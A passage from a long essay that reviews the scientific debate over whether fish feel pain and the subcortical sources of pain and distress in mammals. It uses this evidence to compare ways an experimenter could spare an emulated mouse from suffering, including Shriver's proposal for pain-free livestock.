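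*Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)* (Fruscella, Passantino and Kotzen, 2026) summarises a 2014 paper by Rose and colleagues, which says that most bony fish lack C-fibre nociceptors, the kind responsible for the worst pain in humans. Rose's earlier critique cited a 1971 study that did find C-fibres in fish, so the dispute may be about how many fish have them or what the fibres do. Fish have plenty of A-delta fibres, which carry the sharp pain of a pinprick in people. A shortage of C-fibres might therefore spare fish a long burning ache, but it wouldn't rule out sharp pain from a hook.

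Key also argues against a role in pain for the tectum, the structure Merker's theory would lead us to look at first. Fish without a tectum still startle, and from this he concludes that a fish doesn't need one to respond to touch. But Key holds that we can learn nothing about feeling from reflexes, so the startle reflex can't show that the tectum has no part in pain.

### Fish without a telencephalon

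Since the 1960s, researchers have removed the telencephalon from goldfish and other fish and then given them electric shocks. The operation usually leaves the thalamus and hypothalamus in place, although researchers often call it removing the forebrain. The closest mammalian parallel is Huston and Borbély's thalamic rat, which lost far less brain tissue than a decerebrate rat.

In the usual test, a light comes on in one half of a tank and a shock follows. A fish can escape by swimming to the other half once the shock starts, or avoid the shock by leaving when it sees the light. According to Key's review, fish without a telencephalon escape as quickly as intact fish and dodge a net with similar agility. They are worse at learning to leave before the shock, though many eventually learn.

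Key infers that the escape is a reflex that the fish merely attach to the light. But he regards avoidance learning in rats as consistent with pain, partly because decerebrate rats fail to learn it. If learning that depends on the forebrain is evidence of pain in rats, then the part of a fish's learning that depends on its telencephalon should be some evidence of pain in fish. Key replies that rats have to carry out a more complex escape than swimming into the next chamber. That is a fair criticism of the fish tests and a reason to run a harder one, but it doesn't show that fish would fail it.

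In 2004, Portavella and colleagues taught goldfish to avoid a shock that followed a warning, then removed one part of the pallium. Fish that lost the medial pallium, which many anatomists compare to part of the mammalian amygdala, no longer avoided the shock reliably. Losing the lateral pallium, usually compared to the hippocampus, impaired avoidance only if there had been a gap between the warning and the shock. So at least two parts of the pallium help a goldfish use what it has learned about danger, and neither is the part that Key and others think most likely to correspond to the neocortex.

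These studies don't show which part of the brain produces pain. An intact goldfish may feel the shock through its pallium, while a goldfish without one escapes without feeling anything, as a spinal cord can withdraw a foot. That would support the functional version of the cortical view, with the pallium as the equivalent of the cortex. Alternatively, both fish may feel the shock, and the operated one may be worse at remembering what came before it. The studies do show that the telencephalon contributes to an intact fish's skilful avoidance, so that avoidance can't be used as proof of what a brainstem can do alone.

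It would help to repeat the zebrafish experiment on fish that had lost the telencephalon. If they still gave up the better chamber for a painkiller, the most suggestive sign of pain in fish would not depend on the pallium. If they still rocked and rubbed after acid but no longer gave up the better chamber for the painkiller, the pallium would look much more important. The test would be easy to run on an emulated zebrafish, because an experimenter could silence the pallium and switch it back on in the same animal, though she would still have to decide what the result implied about feeling.

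### A test that most signs of pain fail

Decisions like that need a way to tell good signs of pain from bad ones. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, propose a strict test. They assume that some subjects feel nothing, and say that researchers shouldn't use a response as evidence of pain in fish if any of these subjects can produce it. They call them "S.P.U.D. subjects", after the initials of spinal cords cut off from the brain, plants and protozoa, unaware people, and decerebrate mammals and birds. The people may be unaware of a stimulus because they are asleep or anaesthetised, have blindsight, or saw it too briefly to report.

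Many responses are excluded as evidence of pain. Cats without a midbrain or forebrain have learned that one tone predicts a shock and another doesn't, and have then learned the reverse. Spraying mimosa leaves with lidocaine makes them close less readily near a lit match. By this standard, the fish experiments provide weak evidence of pain.

| Result in fish | Closest response in a subject assumed to feel nothing |
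|---|---|
| Rubbing an injured lip | Decerebrate rats turn to an injury and lick or bite it |
| A weaker response after morphine | Morphine weakens tail withdrawal in decerebrate and spinal rats |
| Learning that a light predicts a shock | Decerebrate cats learn the same about a tone |
| Entering a worse chamber for a painkiller | Former opioid addicts pressed a lever for morphine doses they said they couldn't feel |

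The last comparison is loose because the people already knew how to press a lever, whereas the zebrafish had to find the drug for themselves and give something up to stay near it.

In *Evolution of nociception and pain*, Sneddon (2019) proposes a criterion that also fails this test. She says that an injury with an unpleasant emotional side should change the animal's future behaviour, and that we can conclude from such a change that the animal felt discomfort. But the isolated spinal cords in Grau's experiments also learned from shocks, so a change in future behaviour can't be enough to show discomfort.

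Mason and Lavery put more trust in a few abilities that their subjects don't convincingly have. One is holding information in mind briefly. People with blindsight can shape a hand to grasp an object they say they can't see, but not after a two-second wait. Another is learning an arbitrary new action from its consequences, rather than adjusting a movement the animal already makes. Decerebrate rats could not learn to climb onto a platform to escape a tank of water, but decorticate rats could.

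If learning an arbitrary action is good evidence of feeling, then the fact that rats without a cortex can do it is good evidence against the strict cortical view. Mason and Lavery don't draw this conclusion, but their choice of subjects is compatible with it. They count decerebrate animals as unfeeling but not decorticate ones, noting that researchers have to anaesthetise decorticate animals for further surgery.

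The test depends on assumptions that some people in this debate reject. Devor and Baron think the brainstem generates pain, so on their view a decerebrate rat that bites at its wound may be in pain, and its behaviour can't show that the same behaviour in a trout is poor evidence of pain. Phillips would add that some people who say they saw nothing may have seen something faintly. Mason and Lavery acknowledge both kinds of doubt.

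I think they also go too far in saying that a fish could show every response on the list and still be no more sentient than a potato. A response can occur without pain and still be evidence of pain, if it is more common in animals that feel pain than in those that don't. Limping can have painless causes, but a vet who sees a dog limp is right to suspect that its leg hurts. Potatoes also don't show all of the responses on the list. The plant that reacts to lidocaine, the spinal cord that learns and the person who guesses correctly are separate subjects, while trout and zebrafish each show several of the responses. The test is a good reason to stop treating any single response as proof.

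### Fish, microchips and emulated mice

Better behavioural evidence alone would not persuade Key, because he thinks fish lack the circuits for feeling. He argued this in "Why fish do not feel pain", and commentators disputed two parts of the argument. Devor questioned the premise that human pain depends on the cortex. Brain scans show the cerebellum responding to painful stimuli just as the cortex does, yet nobody thinks pain arises in the cerebellum, because damage there doesn't abolish it. He concluded that the premise is too uncertain to rule out pain in fish.

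According to Fruscella and colleagues, Victoria Braithwaite and Paula Droege accepted the premise for the sake of argument but rejected the step from humans to fish. They argued that evolution often produces the same function through different structures, so fish might have their own structures for pain. They suggested that consciousness probably requires a brain that amplifies the signals it attends to and integrates information widely. On their view, we should ask whether a fish brain can do those things, not whether it has an insula.

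Philosophers call this idea multiple realisation: different physical structures can produce the same mental state. In his 2019 article "Fish and microchips", Michel accepts that pain might be realised in more than one way, but he sees a difficulty in deciding which cases are plausible. Someone who thinks fish brains can realise pain but microchips can't needs a criterion that separates the two, and he argues that nobody can justify one without already assuming which things feel pain. Braithwaite and Droege's proposal has this problem. The evidence that amplification and integration are enough for pain comes from humans, who carry them out with a cortex. Replying that fish manage without one assumes that fish are conscious. Michel concludes that neither side can settle whether fish feel pain.

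The argument works equally well against certainty that fish feel nothing, since Key's list of features also comes from humans. Michel's own confidence that fish are unconscious doesn't follow from the argument either, and has to rest on evidence such as the research on blindsight.

Anyone who worries that an emulated mouse could feel pain has already accepted one case of multiple realisation, because the emulation runs on microchips. But this doesn't commit them to believing that fish feel pain. The emulation has the mouse's causal organisation in a different material, while a fish has living neurons, as a mouse does, but organised differently. Someone who thinks pain depends on organisation could consistently believe that the emulated mouse suffers and a real trout doesn't, and someone who thinks it depends on living tissue could believe the reverse. So even a convincing demonstration of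 pain in fish wouldn't settle whether an emulated mouse could feel pain.

### The dispute since 2024

In 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers released the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. It says the evidence indicates "at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in all vertebrates" and in many invertebrates, and that people should consider this when making decisions that affect those animals' welfare. Nearly 600 people have signed it, according to Scientific American.

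The signatories include Solms and others who think consciousness begins below the cortex, but also the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who leans towards the cortical view. Signing is consistent with his view because a realistic possibility can be far from probable, and because a fish might be conscious through its pallium. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many researchers think a brainstem is enough for consciousness.

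Some researchers, including Michel, are still sceptical. Shortly before the declaration, Key, Rose and a group of mostly fisheries and marine scientists published a long review arguing that the evidence for pain in fish and aquatic invertebrates does not withstand scrutiny. Some sceptics also worry that wrongly classifying fish as sentient will harm people. Mason and Lavery answer that it is reasonable to protect fish while remaining unsure, and for that reason they treat their own zebrafish as sentient.

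Counting publications gives a misleading impression of agreement. *A Kettle of Fish*, a review of research from 1990 to 2020, found 470 references to emotional states and similar traits in fish across 349 articles. In nearly all of them, the researchers assumed that fish have the trait. Only 10 results came from studies that investigated whether they do; eight were positive and two were inconclusive. Many of the specialists who replied to Key were more cautious. Mason and Lavery found that 83% of 43 responses took no firm position on whether fish can feel pain.

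Writing about fish farming in February 2026, Fruscella and colleagues say there is strong evidence that fish are sentient, but also that their capacity for pain remains controversial. Most of their reasons for believing in fish pain, such as nociceptors, stress hormones and the effects of morphine, would not count as evidence under Mason and Lavery's test. Draguhn and colleagues report that most researchers and most rules on laboratory animals nevertheless treat all vertebrates as able to feel pain. For a living zebrafish, this usually means giving an anaesthetic before surgery, which is cheap and does no harm if the fish turns out to feel nothing.

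## Subcortical sources of distress and the effects of blocking them

If structures below the cortex can produce pain or fear, an experimenter who wants to spare an emulated mouse from both has to block something below its cortex. Physiologists and surgeons have interrupted the pathway that carries pain signals from the skin at nearly every level, usually in animals and sometimes in people. A block near the skin can prevent almost all pain from injury, but it doesn't prevent fear, air hunger or nausea, which can arise through other routes. A block further up can affect several kinds of distress, but some damage near the top of the pathway causes pain instead of relieving it.

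### People without working nociceptors

Nociceptors rely heavily on Nav1.7, a channel that lets sodium into the cell and amplifies small changes in voltage until the nerve fires. A few people inherit two faulty copies of the gene for this channel and grow up with burns and broken bones that don't hurt.

McDermott, Weir and colleagues (2019), in *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception*, tested three such people, aged 31 to 44. They used fine electrodes to record from 38 C-fibres, the slow fibres that normally include the nociceptors for burning pain. None behaved like a nociceptor. Some carried signals about temperature or light touch, and others helped control blood vessels and sweating. The participants felt touch and vibration normally, but they were less sensitive than other people to warmth and cold and had no sense of smell.

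The researchers also put mustard oil on the participants' skin. Ten healthy people all said it stung and burned. The three participants felt no pain, yet their skin flushed around the oil. Nerve endings cause this kind of flush, so some fibres had apparently detected the irritant and fired over a short distance. Because the participants could report that nothing hurt, this is a clear case of nociception without pain.

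One of the three also had a brain scan while a heated patch of his skin was covered in capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot. He rated the pain at zero, while 12 healthy people averaged about 50 on the same scale. Blood flow still rose in his primary somatosensory cortex and in parts of his cingulate cortex. But he differed clearly from the healthy group on a measure that weights activity across the whole brain to predict how much pain a person reports. One participant is weak evidence, but the result fits Wager's view that some patterns of activity track pain even though the individual regions don't.

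The missing nociceptors are the obvious explanation for the condition, but they may not fully explain it. Nav1.7 also occurs in the thalamus, hypothalamus and amygdala, and animals that lack the channel make more of their own opioids. In 2015 Michael Minett and colleagues gave naloxone, which blocks opioids, to a woman with the condition, and she began to find heat painful. If the same is true of other people with the condition, some injury signals still reach their brains and can be turned into pain there.

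Drug companies have tried to reproduce the condition by blocking the channel in adults. McDermott and colleagues doubt that a drug could fully reproduce it, because people with the condition seem to have lost all working nociceptors. Mice without the channel keep a normal supply of nerve endings in the skin, and some still pull away from painful stimuli. An experimenter could avoid this difficulty in an emulated mouse by removing the input from every nociceptor. She could also leave intact the sense of smell and the fibres that make gentle stroking pleasant. *Nav1.7 is required for normal C-low threshold mechanoreceptor function* found that these fibres worked abnormally in six people with the condition.

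The mouse would then feel no pain from a burn, whether or not pain needs the cortex. But she wanted to study how it responds to injury, and its brain would no longer receive any sign of one. The mouse could also still be terrified.

### Projection neurons in the dorsal horn

Projection neurons carry the dorsal horn's output to the brain. In the cat, about 6,000 spinal neurons project to the parabrachial nucleus and about 1,500 to the thalamus, according to *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape*. Textbook diagrams usually show the thalamic route as the larger one. Cutting only that route would leave most of the projection to the brainstem intact.

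In 1999 Patrick Mantyh's laboratory killed many of these projection neurons in rats with a toxin attached to substance P, a signalling molecule that the cells take up. The rats still reacted normally to mildly painful stimuli, but they developed much less of the tenderness that usually follows inflammation or nerve injury. In 2019 Tianwen Huang and colleagues killed a different, partly overlapping group of spinal neurons in mice. These mice still jerked away from a pinprick, but they no longer showed the prolonged licking that normally follows a pinch or a burn, or learned to avoid a place where something had hurt them.

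Both experiments spared the spinal withdrawal reflex. Huang's mice are more useful to an experimenter because they also lost learned avoidance. The loss of avoidance doesn't show where pain arises, since every structure that might produce pain had lost the same signal.

Surgeons have made a cruder version of this block in people with severe cancer pain. In a cordotomy, they cut the bundle of fibres that carries pain and temperature signals up one side of the spinal cord, and the patient loses both sensations on the opposite side of the body below the cut. The relief can be excellent, but pain often returns after months or years, and some patients develop a new pain in the numb area. The operation doesn't relieve toothache or other facial pain, because the bundle doesn't carry signals from the face.

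### The parabrachial alarm

The parabrachial nucleus receives much more than injury signals. Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington has concentrated on the neurons there that make CGRP, a signalling molecule. *Encoding of danger by parabrachial CGRP neurons* (2018) describes recordings from individual cells in mice. Most responded to shock, heat, itch and a bacterial toxin that makes mice ill. They fell quiet while a mouse ate and became active when it was full. They also responded to unfamiliar food and to a tone that had come before shocks, even when nothing was hurting the mouse.

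In *Dissociable control of unconditioned responses and associative fear learning*, Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested what the cells can cause by making them sensitive to light and switching them on through an optical fibre. At 30 pulses a second, eight mice froze, typically within half a second, while six control mice did not. Heart rate fell sharply after about 20 seconds. At 15 pulses a second, the mice didn't freeze and their hearts beat faster. In groups of four, mice learned to freeze at a tone that came before the light, and stayed away from the exposed arms of a raised maze.

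The same team traced where the cells' fibres go and then stimulated the fibres at one destination at a time.

| Destination | Share of labelled fibres | Effect of stimulating the fibres there |
|---|---|---|
| Central amygdala | About 40% | Front part: faster heart and breathing. Rear part: some freezing |
| Substantia innominata, in the base of the forebrain | About 20% | Some freezing, faster heart |
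| Bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, an extension of the amygdala | About 15% | Some freezing, faster heart and breathing |
| Parasubthalamic nucleus, in the hypothalamus | About 10% | Freezing about 40% of the time, slightly faster heart |
| Taste region of the thalamus | About 10% | Freezing about 40% of the time, no change in heart or breathing |
| Insular cortex | About 5% | Not tested |

About 95% of these fibres end below the cortex, so silencing an emulated mouse's cortex would leave nearly all of this alarm system connected. The fibres to the thalamus and the substantia innominata also helped the mice learn fear. Only stimulating several destinations together, or the cells themselves, produced the full response of profound freezing and a slow heart, so blocking the amygdala alone would probably leave much of the alarm system working.

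These mice had an intact cortex, which the thalamus and amygdala could have activated. Freezing also isn't the same as feeling afraid. Bowen and colleagues point out that an animal being hurt normally flees or pulls away, and freezes later when something reminds it of the place. The light seems to have produced something closer to dread than to the pain of a burn.

### What silencing the alarm leaves behind

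Researchers usually silence the CGRP cells with tetanus toxin, which stops neurons from releasing transmitters. Mice treated this way show less fear of a tone that preceded shocks and less wariness of new food. Van Strien and Hollmann describe a more selective experiment, in which inactivating parabrachial neurons that project to the amygdala relieved the extra pain that follows an injury but didn't change the response to an ordinary painful stimulus. They also report that the parabrachial nucleus can drive escape through its connections to the reticular formation, a network in the core of the brainstem, without involving higher regions. So a mouse might lose much of its fear of a hot plate but still jump off it.

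Many danger-related motivational responses don't require the CGRP molecule (*Calcitonin gene related peptide α is dispensable for many danger-related motivational responses*), and the cells that release it can presumably still signal danger with their other transmitters. Deleting the molecule from an emulation without silencing those cells might therefore change very little.

Other parabrachial cells carry distress too. *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception* (Phua, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes a group that responds to injury and projects to the hypothalamus, separate from the group that projects to the amygdala. Activating it made mice eat less. *Parabrachial Ntsr1 neurons modulate food intake and anxiety* (Pauli, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes another group that makes mice more anxious. *Parabrachial bombesin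 receptor subtype 3 neurons facilitate heat hypersensitivity in persistent pain* reports a further type of cell that hardly responds to heat in a healthy mouse but increases sensitivity to heat after inflammation or nerve damage.

Silencing the whole parabrachial nucleus would be the simplest approach, but *Sex differences in the role of parabrachial in nociception and pain* notes that suppressing its activity also lowers arousal. A mouse that then ignored a burn might be free of pain or might only be half asleep. Either outcome would be acceptable to someone who only wants to prevent suffering, but an experimenter who wants to study a waking animal needs to block the pain without making the animal drowsy.

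### Hunger and lasting pain

The brain can already turn down part of this system. *A Neural Circuit for the Suppression of Pain* (Alhadeff, Su and colleagues, 2018) found that hungry mice reacted less to lasting, inflammatory pain, but just as much to a brief painful stimulus. Activating the hunger neurons that project from the hypothalamus to the parabrachial nucleus reduced the response to inflammatory pain as much as hunger or a painkiller did. These neurons act there partly through neuropeptide Y, which binds to the Y1 receptor.

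In 2025 the same laboratory, led by Nicholas Betley at the University of Pennsylvania, published a study in Nature of the cells with Y1 receptors. According to Penn Today, the cells in animals responded briefly to a sudden painful stimulus but fired steadily throughout lasting pain, even after its outward signs had faded. Thirst and fear, like hunger, reduced lasting pain. Betley's group had expected the cells to form a distinct cluster but found them scattered among many other cell types in the nucleus.

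If that steady firing reflects pain, a mouse can look recovered and still hurt. Fear also makes behaviour an unreliable measure of suffering. A frightened mouse licks a sore paw less, so an observer who scores only licking could mistake its fear for relief from pain.

The findings also suggest that acting directly on the Y1 receptors could relieve pain without making a mouse hungry. Hunger is unpleasant, so starving an emulated mouse to spare it pain would replace one form of distress with another. Acting on the receptors probably wouldn't relieve the sharp pain of the burn itself, because hunger doesn't reduce the response to brief injuries.

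### Stimulating the midbrain in patients

The periaqueductal grey, which organises defensive behaviour, receives signals from the dorsal horn, the parabrachial nucleus, the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the cortex. In 1969 the neurosurgeon Blaine Nashold and two colleagues described stimulating this part of the midbrain in awake patients, who reported pain and strongly unpleasant emotions, including fear. Baron and colleagues, who think pain arises in the brainstem, cite the study.

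The patients' reports are valuable because rats can't say that they are frightened. But we can't tell from them whether the midbrain produced the fear or pain on its own, because every patient had a working cortex. The periaqueductal grey sends fibres up to the thalamus and hypothalamus, which can activate the cortex within a fraction of a second. The spinothalamic tract also passes close by on its way to the thalamus, so current from the electrode could have set off an artificial injury signal in it. Patients need the cortex to describe anything, so if surgeons could disconnect it first, they would lose the reports that make the experiment better than one on rats.

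Surgeons have also stimulated the periaqueductal grey to relieve chronic pain, sometimes successfully. Some parts of it drive escape, while others promote stillness and pain relief. Silencing all of it would therefore remove a source of pain relief along with a possible source of fear.

Damaging the periaqueductal grey can also hide distress. In 1988 LeDoux and colleagues trained rats to fear a tone and then destroyed part of this region. The rats no longer froze when they heard the tone, but their blood pressure still rose. Damage to the lateral hypothalamus abolished the rise in blood pressure but not the freezing. The rats could still detect the threat after either operation. An emulated mouse that walked about calmly after losing its periaqueductal grey could be just as afraid as before.

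### Descending control

The brain also changes the injury signal before the signal reaches it. In the early 1900s Charles Sherrington found that withdrawal reflexes became stronger after he cut the spinal cord, which suggested that the brain normally restrains them. *The Cerebral Signature for Pain Perception and Its Modulation* (Tracey and Mantyh, 2007) describes the system now thought to be responsible. The frontal and anterior cingulate cortex, the insula, the amygdala and the hypothalamus all influence the periaqueductal grey. The periaqueductal grey acts mainly through the rostral ventromedial medulla, a region lower in the brainstem that sends fibres down to the dorsal horn.

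Some cells in that region, called ON cells, strengthen nociceptive signals in the cord, and others, called OFF cells, weaken them. The balance between them helps determine how much of a burn signal gets through. A person running from a fire may hardly notice a burn that would be agonising at home. In one of Tracey's experiments, people rated a painful stimulus as milder when something distracted them, and their periaqueductal grey became more active. The people with the largest drop in pain also had the largest rise in activity there.

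Van Strien and Hollmann report that the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus that supplies the brain and spinal cord with noradrenaline, can reduce pain soon after an injury but may add to it once pain becomes chronic. In chronic pain, the pathways that strengthen pain signals can also come to dominate, so the cord passes on more than it should.

Descending control is the likely reason that morphine fails to quieten decerebrate rats, and it could also explain why rats anaesthetised through the mesopontine site ignore a pinch. It also makes silencing the cortex riskier, because an emulated mouse would lose whatever signals its cortex had been sending to the periaqueductal grey. The burn signal reaching the parabrachial nucleus would get stronger if those signals had mostly been holding pain back, and weaker if they had mostly been making it worse. An experimenter could find out which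 by recording the dorsal horn's output before and after silencing the cortex, if the emulation included a dorsal horn and the fibres that descend to it.

### Pain from the thalamus

Stimulating the thalamus can also hurt. In 1994 Frederick Lenz and colleagues reported that stimulating the thalamus of a patient who had once had angina caused the same heart pain, which started and stopped with the current. In 1998 Karen Davis and colleagues showed that stimulating the thalamus of people who had lost a limb could produce sensations, sometimes painful, in the missing limb.

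So the thalamus can start pain that is felt in a healthy part of the body. A contribution from the cortex is even harder to rule out here than in the midbrain, because these thalamic cells mainly relay signals to the cortex.

Silencing some subcortical sources of distress reduces responses to injury. *Gustatory thalamic neurons mediate aversive behaviors* reports that mice needed a firmer touch before they withdrew a paw when a group of cells was silenced in the taste region of the thalamus, which receives parabrachial alarm signals. On a hot surface, they also showed fewer signs of pain and made fewer attempts to escape. The responses did not disappear.

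Destroying other parts of the thalamus can cause pain. *A New Version of the Thalamic Disinhibition Hypothesis of Central Pain* (Craig, 1998) estimates that 2% to 8% of stroke patients develop central pain, which is pain caused by damage to the brain or spinal cord. The rate is at least 20% when the stroke affects the rear outer part of the thalamus. Patients describe burning, aching or icy pain, usually on one side of the body, in an area where they can no longer feel temperature properly. A cool breeze may make it worse. The pain can begin days or years after the stroke, and opioids rarely help.

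In 1911 Henry Head and Gordon Holmes proposed that the outer thalamus normally restrains the inner thalamus, and that a stroke removes this restraint. Craig thinks the restraint comes from the sense of cold. His model is the thermal grill illusion, in which a person puts a hand on alternating bars at 20°C and 40°C. Neither temperature is painful alone, but together they produce an icy burning.

Craig explains the illusion with two kinds of spinal cell. One kind signals harmless cooling. The other, which he calls HPC, responds to harmful heat, pinching and cold, and begins to fire at about 24°C as the skin cools. A surface at 20°C activates both, but the cooling cells fire more and mask the burning. The warm bars halve the activity of the cooling cells but do not affect the HPC cells. Craig subtracts the average firing of the cooling cells from that of the HPC cells, and the result correctly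 predicts that the grill will hurt about as much as a uniform surface at 10°C. In his account, a stroke that damages the pathway for cooling permanently ends this masking.

The idea explains why the pain appears where patients have lost the sense of temperature, and why cool air makes it worse. Craig also claims that the anterior cingulate plays a critical role in the burning. This is harder to accept, because Roger lost almost all of his anterior cingulate and still rated iced water as the worst pain on the scale.

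Central pain can occur without any injury to the painful limb, but it may still depend on ordinary signals from that limb. In 2018 Simon Haroutounian and colleagues injected a local anaesthetic around the nerves to the painful limb in eight people with pain after a stroke. All eight got substantial relief, and for most of them it was complete. The study was small and had no placebo group. If the result is right, the damaged brain misinterprets harmless signals from the limb as pain rather than generating the pain entirely by itself.

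In an emulation, silencing only nociceptors might therefore not stop central pain, because other fibres could sustain it. An experimenter who disabled the temperature pathway in the thalamus to block the pain of a burn might give the mouse a burning pain it would not otherwise have had. If rodents resemble people in this respect, that pain might not appear until long after the experimenter had stopped looking for it.

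### Distress without an injury signal

Fear often begins with something an animal sees or hears. Kang et al. (2022) cite separate pathways for threats sensed through touch, sight and hearing, so a block that stops the signal from a burn won't necessarily stop the fear signal triggered by seeing a cat.

Silencing the parabrachial CGRP cells only partly reduces fear. *A top-down insular cortex circuit crucial for non-nociceptive fear learning* compares ten mice whose CGRP cells had been silenced with 13 controls. The silenced mice formed weaker memories of a visual threat, but they still reacted defensively to a dark shape looming overhead. In *Parabrachial CGRP neurons modulate active defensive behavior under a naturalistic threat*, a robot chased mice around an arena. Mice with silenced cells froze and fled less than controls, but they froze more with each chase, so they were presumably still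 learning fear through some other pathway. Silencing the cells only during the chase reduced fear at the time but not the next day. The cells may have fired in a burst when the light used to silence them was switched off, and an experimenter would need to watch for the same effect in an emulation.

Air hunger begins when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood and chemical sensors, mainly in the brainstem, detect it. The feeling doesn't depend on nociceptors or on the effort of breathing. In 1990 Robert Banzett and colleagues paralysed healthy volunteers with a drug, ventilated them by machine, and let their carbon dioxide rise. The volunteers reported the same desperate need for air as they had before the paralysis, although they could not gasp or struggle.

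Blocking the amygdala doesn't reliably prevent panic. In 2013 Feinstein and colleagues asked three people whose amygdala had been destroyed on both sides to inhale air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide. All three panicked, including a woman known for showing almost no fear of snakes, spiders or horror films. Their cortex was largely intact, so the panic could have arisen there or in the brainstem.

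The parabrachial nucleus seems to take part in the response to rising carbon dioxide. In 2017 Satvinder Kaur and colleagues found that mice with its CGRP cells silenced slept through a rise in carbon dioxide but still woke to a sound. An emulated mouse with these cells silenced might therefore sleep through a lack of air. But waking is a poor measure of air hunger, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mouse would feel it if it were already awake.

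Nausea usually starts with toxins in the blood or signals from the gut, which enter the brain through the medulla, at the bottom of the brainstem. The bacterial toxin that activated the CGRP cells in Palmiter's mice produces this kind of illness without any wound. Cutting every pain fibre from the skin would stop an emulated mouse from feeling a burn, but it would not block those signals, so the mouse could still feel sick.

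## Where an intervention in an emulation would have to act

Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, an experimenter who can't find out whether an emulated mouse feels anything should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties" as the original (quoted in BioEdge). Hurting the emulated mouse would then be as wrong as hurting a real one.

The principle no longer applies if there is good evidence against it. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg gives the example of an emulation whose internal electrical activity looks nothing like the animal's. He thinks activity like an epileptic seizure would also suggest that the emulation isn't conscious, but he finds that case more worrying. He is right to worry, because Isnard's patient felt intense burning during seizures that began in a small part of the cortex.

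Sandberg doesn't want to ban experiments on emulations, and in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* he suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. Scientists already use anaesthetics and painkillers to reduce living animals' suffering, and *The Interests of Digital Minds* expects research on digital subjects to bring new opportunities for ethical treatment as well as new problems. One opportunity is a painkiller without side effects. Morphine makes animals drowsy and works less well with repeated use, but Sandberg told Ars Technica that a programmer could leave out the signals that correspond to pain.

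To do that, the programmer has to know which signals those are. Silencing the nociceptors avoids this problem, because it stops a burn from hurting no matter where in the brain pain arises. Leaving out a "pain system" inside the brain is riskier, because people disagree about what belongs to it. Neither measure covers everything that could make an emulated mouse miserable. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, a report on one of Sandberg's talks, raises the possibility that a virtual environment would be too boring, a problem that blocking pain would not fix.

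### Shriver's livestock

The philosopher Adam Shriver has made the best-known proposal for removing suffering by changing the cortex. In *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009), he argues that farmers should replace their animals with ones genetically engineered to mind pain less. He reasons that too few people will give up meat, so this could prevent a great deal of suffering that vegetarianism won't. Like many pain researchers, he links the unpleasantness of pain to the anterior cingulate and the insula.

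Two experiments on mice persuaded him that the technology was close. Feng Wei and colleagues deleted the genes for AC1 and AC8, enzymes that help to strengthen connections in the anterior cingulate after an injury. The mice reacted normally to a hot plate and to heat on the tail, but they licked the paw much less after a formalin injection. Both enzymes also occur elsewhere in the brain. To test whether the cingulate was responsible, the researchers injected it with forskolin, a drug that boosts the chemical pathway the enzymes belong to, and the licking came back.

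Zhou-Feng Chen and colleagues searched an atlas of gene activity for genes highly active in the anterior cingulate but not in other areas. One was the gene for a small protein called P311. Mice without it were as sensitive to heat and pressure as other mice, but they didn't learn to avoid a place where they had received formalin.

Wei's result is weaker than it looks, because the brainstem can organise the whole response to formalin. Less licking may mean only that the cingulate was no longer strengthening that response. Chen's test is better, because mice have to learn to avoid a place, but like Johansen's rats, they may only have failed to remember it. The human evidence is also less favourable than Shriver assumed. He cites patients with cingulate lesions who still feel pain but no longer find it unpleasant. Roger, however, lost nearly all of his anterior cingulate and found iced water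 unbearable.

Shriver grants that the deletions might not remove all the unpleasantness and might not work in cows or pigs. He also says that losing AC1 and AC8 would reduce only persistent pain. In a later online discussion, he cited work by Corder and colleagues in which the basolateral amygdala, which lies below the cortex, plays a central part in making pain unpleasant. He added that all the regions linked to unpleasantness do many other things, so their part in pain is hard to isolate.

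The anterior cingulate's other functions matter to an experimenter. Mother mammals stop responding to the cries of their young after surgeons remove it. Shriver mentions this because farmers take calves from dairy cows about once a year, which seems to distress the cows. A cow that ignores her calf might feel no grief, or she might still feel it but be unable to act on it.

Some people would object to the proposal even if it worked perfectly. A blog post from the Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute in Oxford, cites a survey in which vegetarians and members of animal protection groups strongly opposed breeding pain-free laboratory animals. Someone who thinks we have no right to use animals at all has little reason to accept their use just because they feel no pain.

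### Six interventions compared

An experimenter with an emulated mouse could intervene in the cingulate, but could also stop the burn signal before it gets there, silence the brainstem's alarm system, make the mouse unconscious or stop the program.

| Intervention | If pain needs the cortex | If subcortical structures are enough | Distress left over | Cost to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
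| Withhold injury signals | The burn doesn't hurt | The burn doesn't hurt | Fear, air hunger, nausea, central pain | The nervous system has no injury to respond to |
| Block the dorsal horn's output to the brain | A burn on the body doesn't hurt | The same | As above, and pain from the face | Only the spinal cord's response remains |
| Silence parabrachial output | The burn probably still hurts | Less fear, and perhaps less pain | Pain through other routes, some fear and panic | Changes in appetite, fear learning and perhaps wakefulness |
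| Silence the cortical pain areas | Less pain at best, since other cortex may produce it | The burn still hurts, perhaps more | Possibly all of it | Attention and learned avoidance become unreliable |
| Suppress arousal | No pain, if the mouse is deeply unconscious | The same, but only if the suppression reaches the source of pain | Bad dreams, or pain after waking | No waking behaviour |
| Pause the run | No pain while it is paused | The same | Whatever the mouse was feeling, once the run resumes | No data during the pause |

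Withholding injury signals works whether or not pain needs the cortex, but it removes what a pain experiment is meant to study. Most other experiments lose little without these signals. A researcher studying how an emulated mouse remembers a maze doesn't need working nociceptors, and it would be hard to justify leaving them on.

Blocking the dorsal horn's output suits research on the spinal cord. The burn signal still reaches the cord, so the experimenter could study how the withdrawal reflex grows more excitable after an injury, as Woolf did in decerebrate rats. She would have to silence the output neurons but not the local circuits that feed them, and she would need a separate block for the face.

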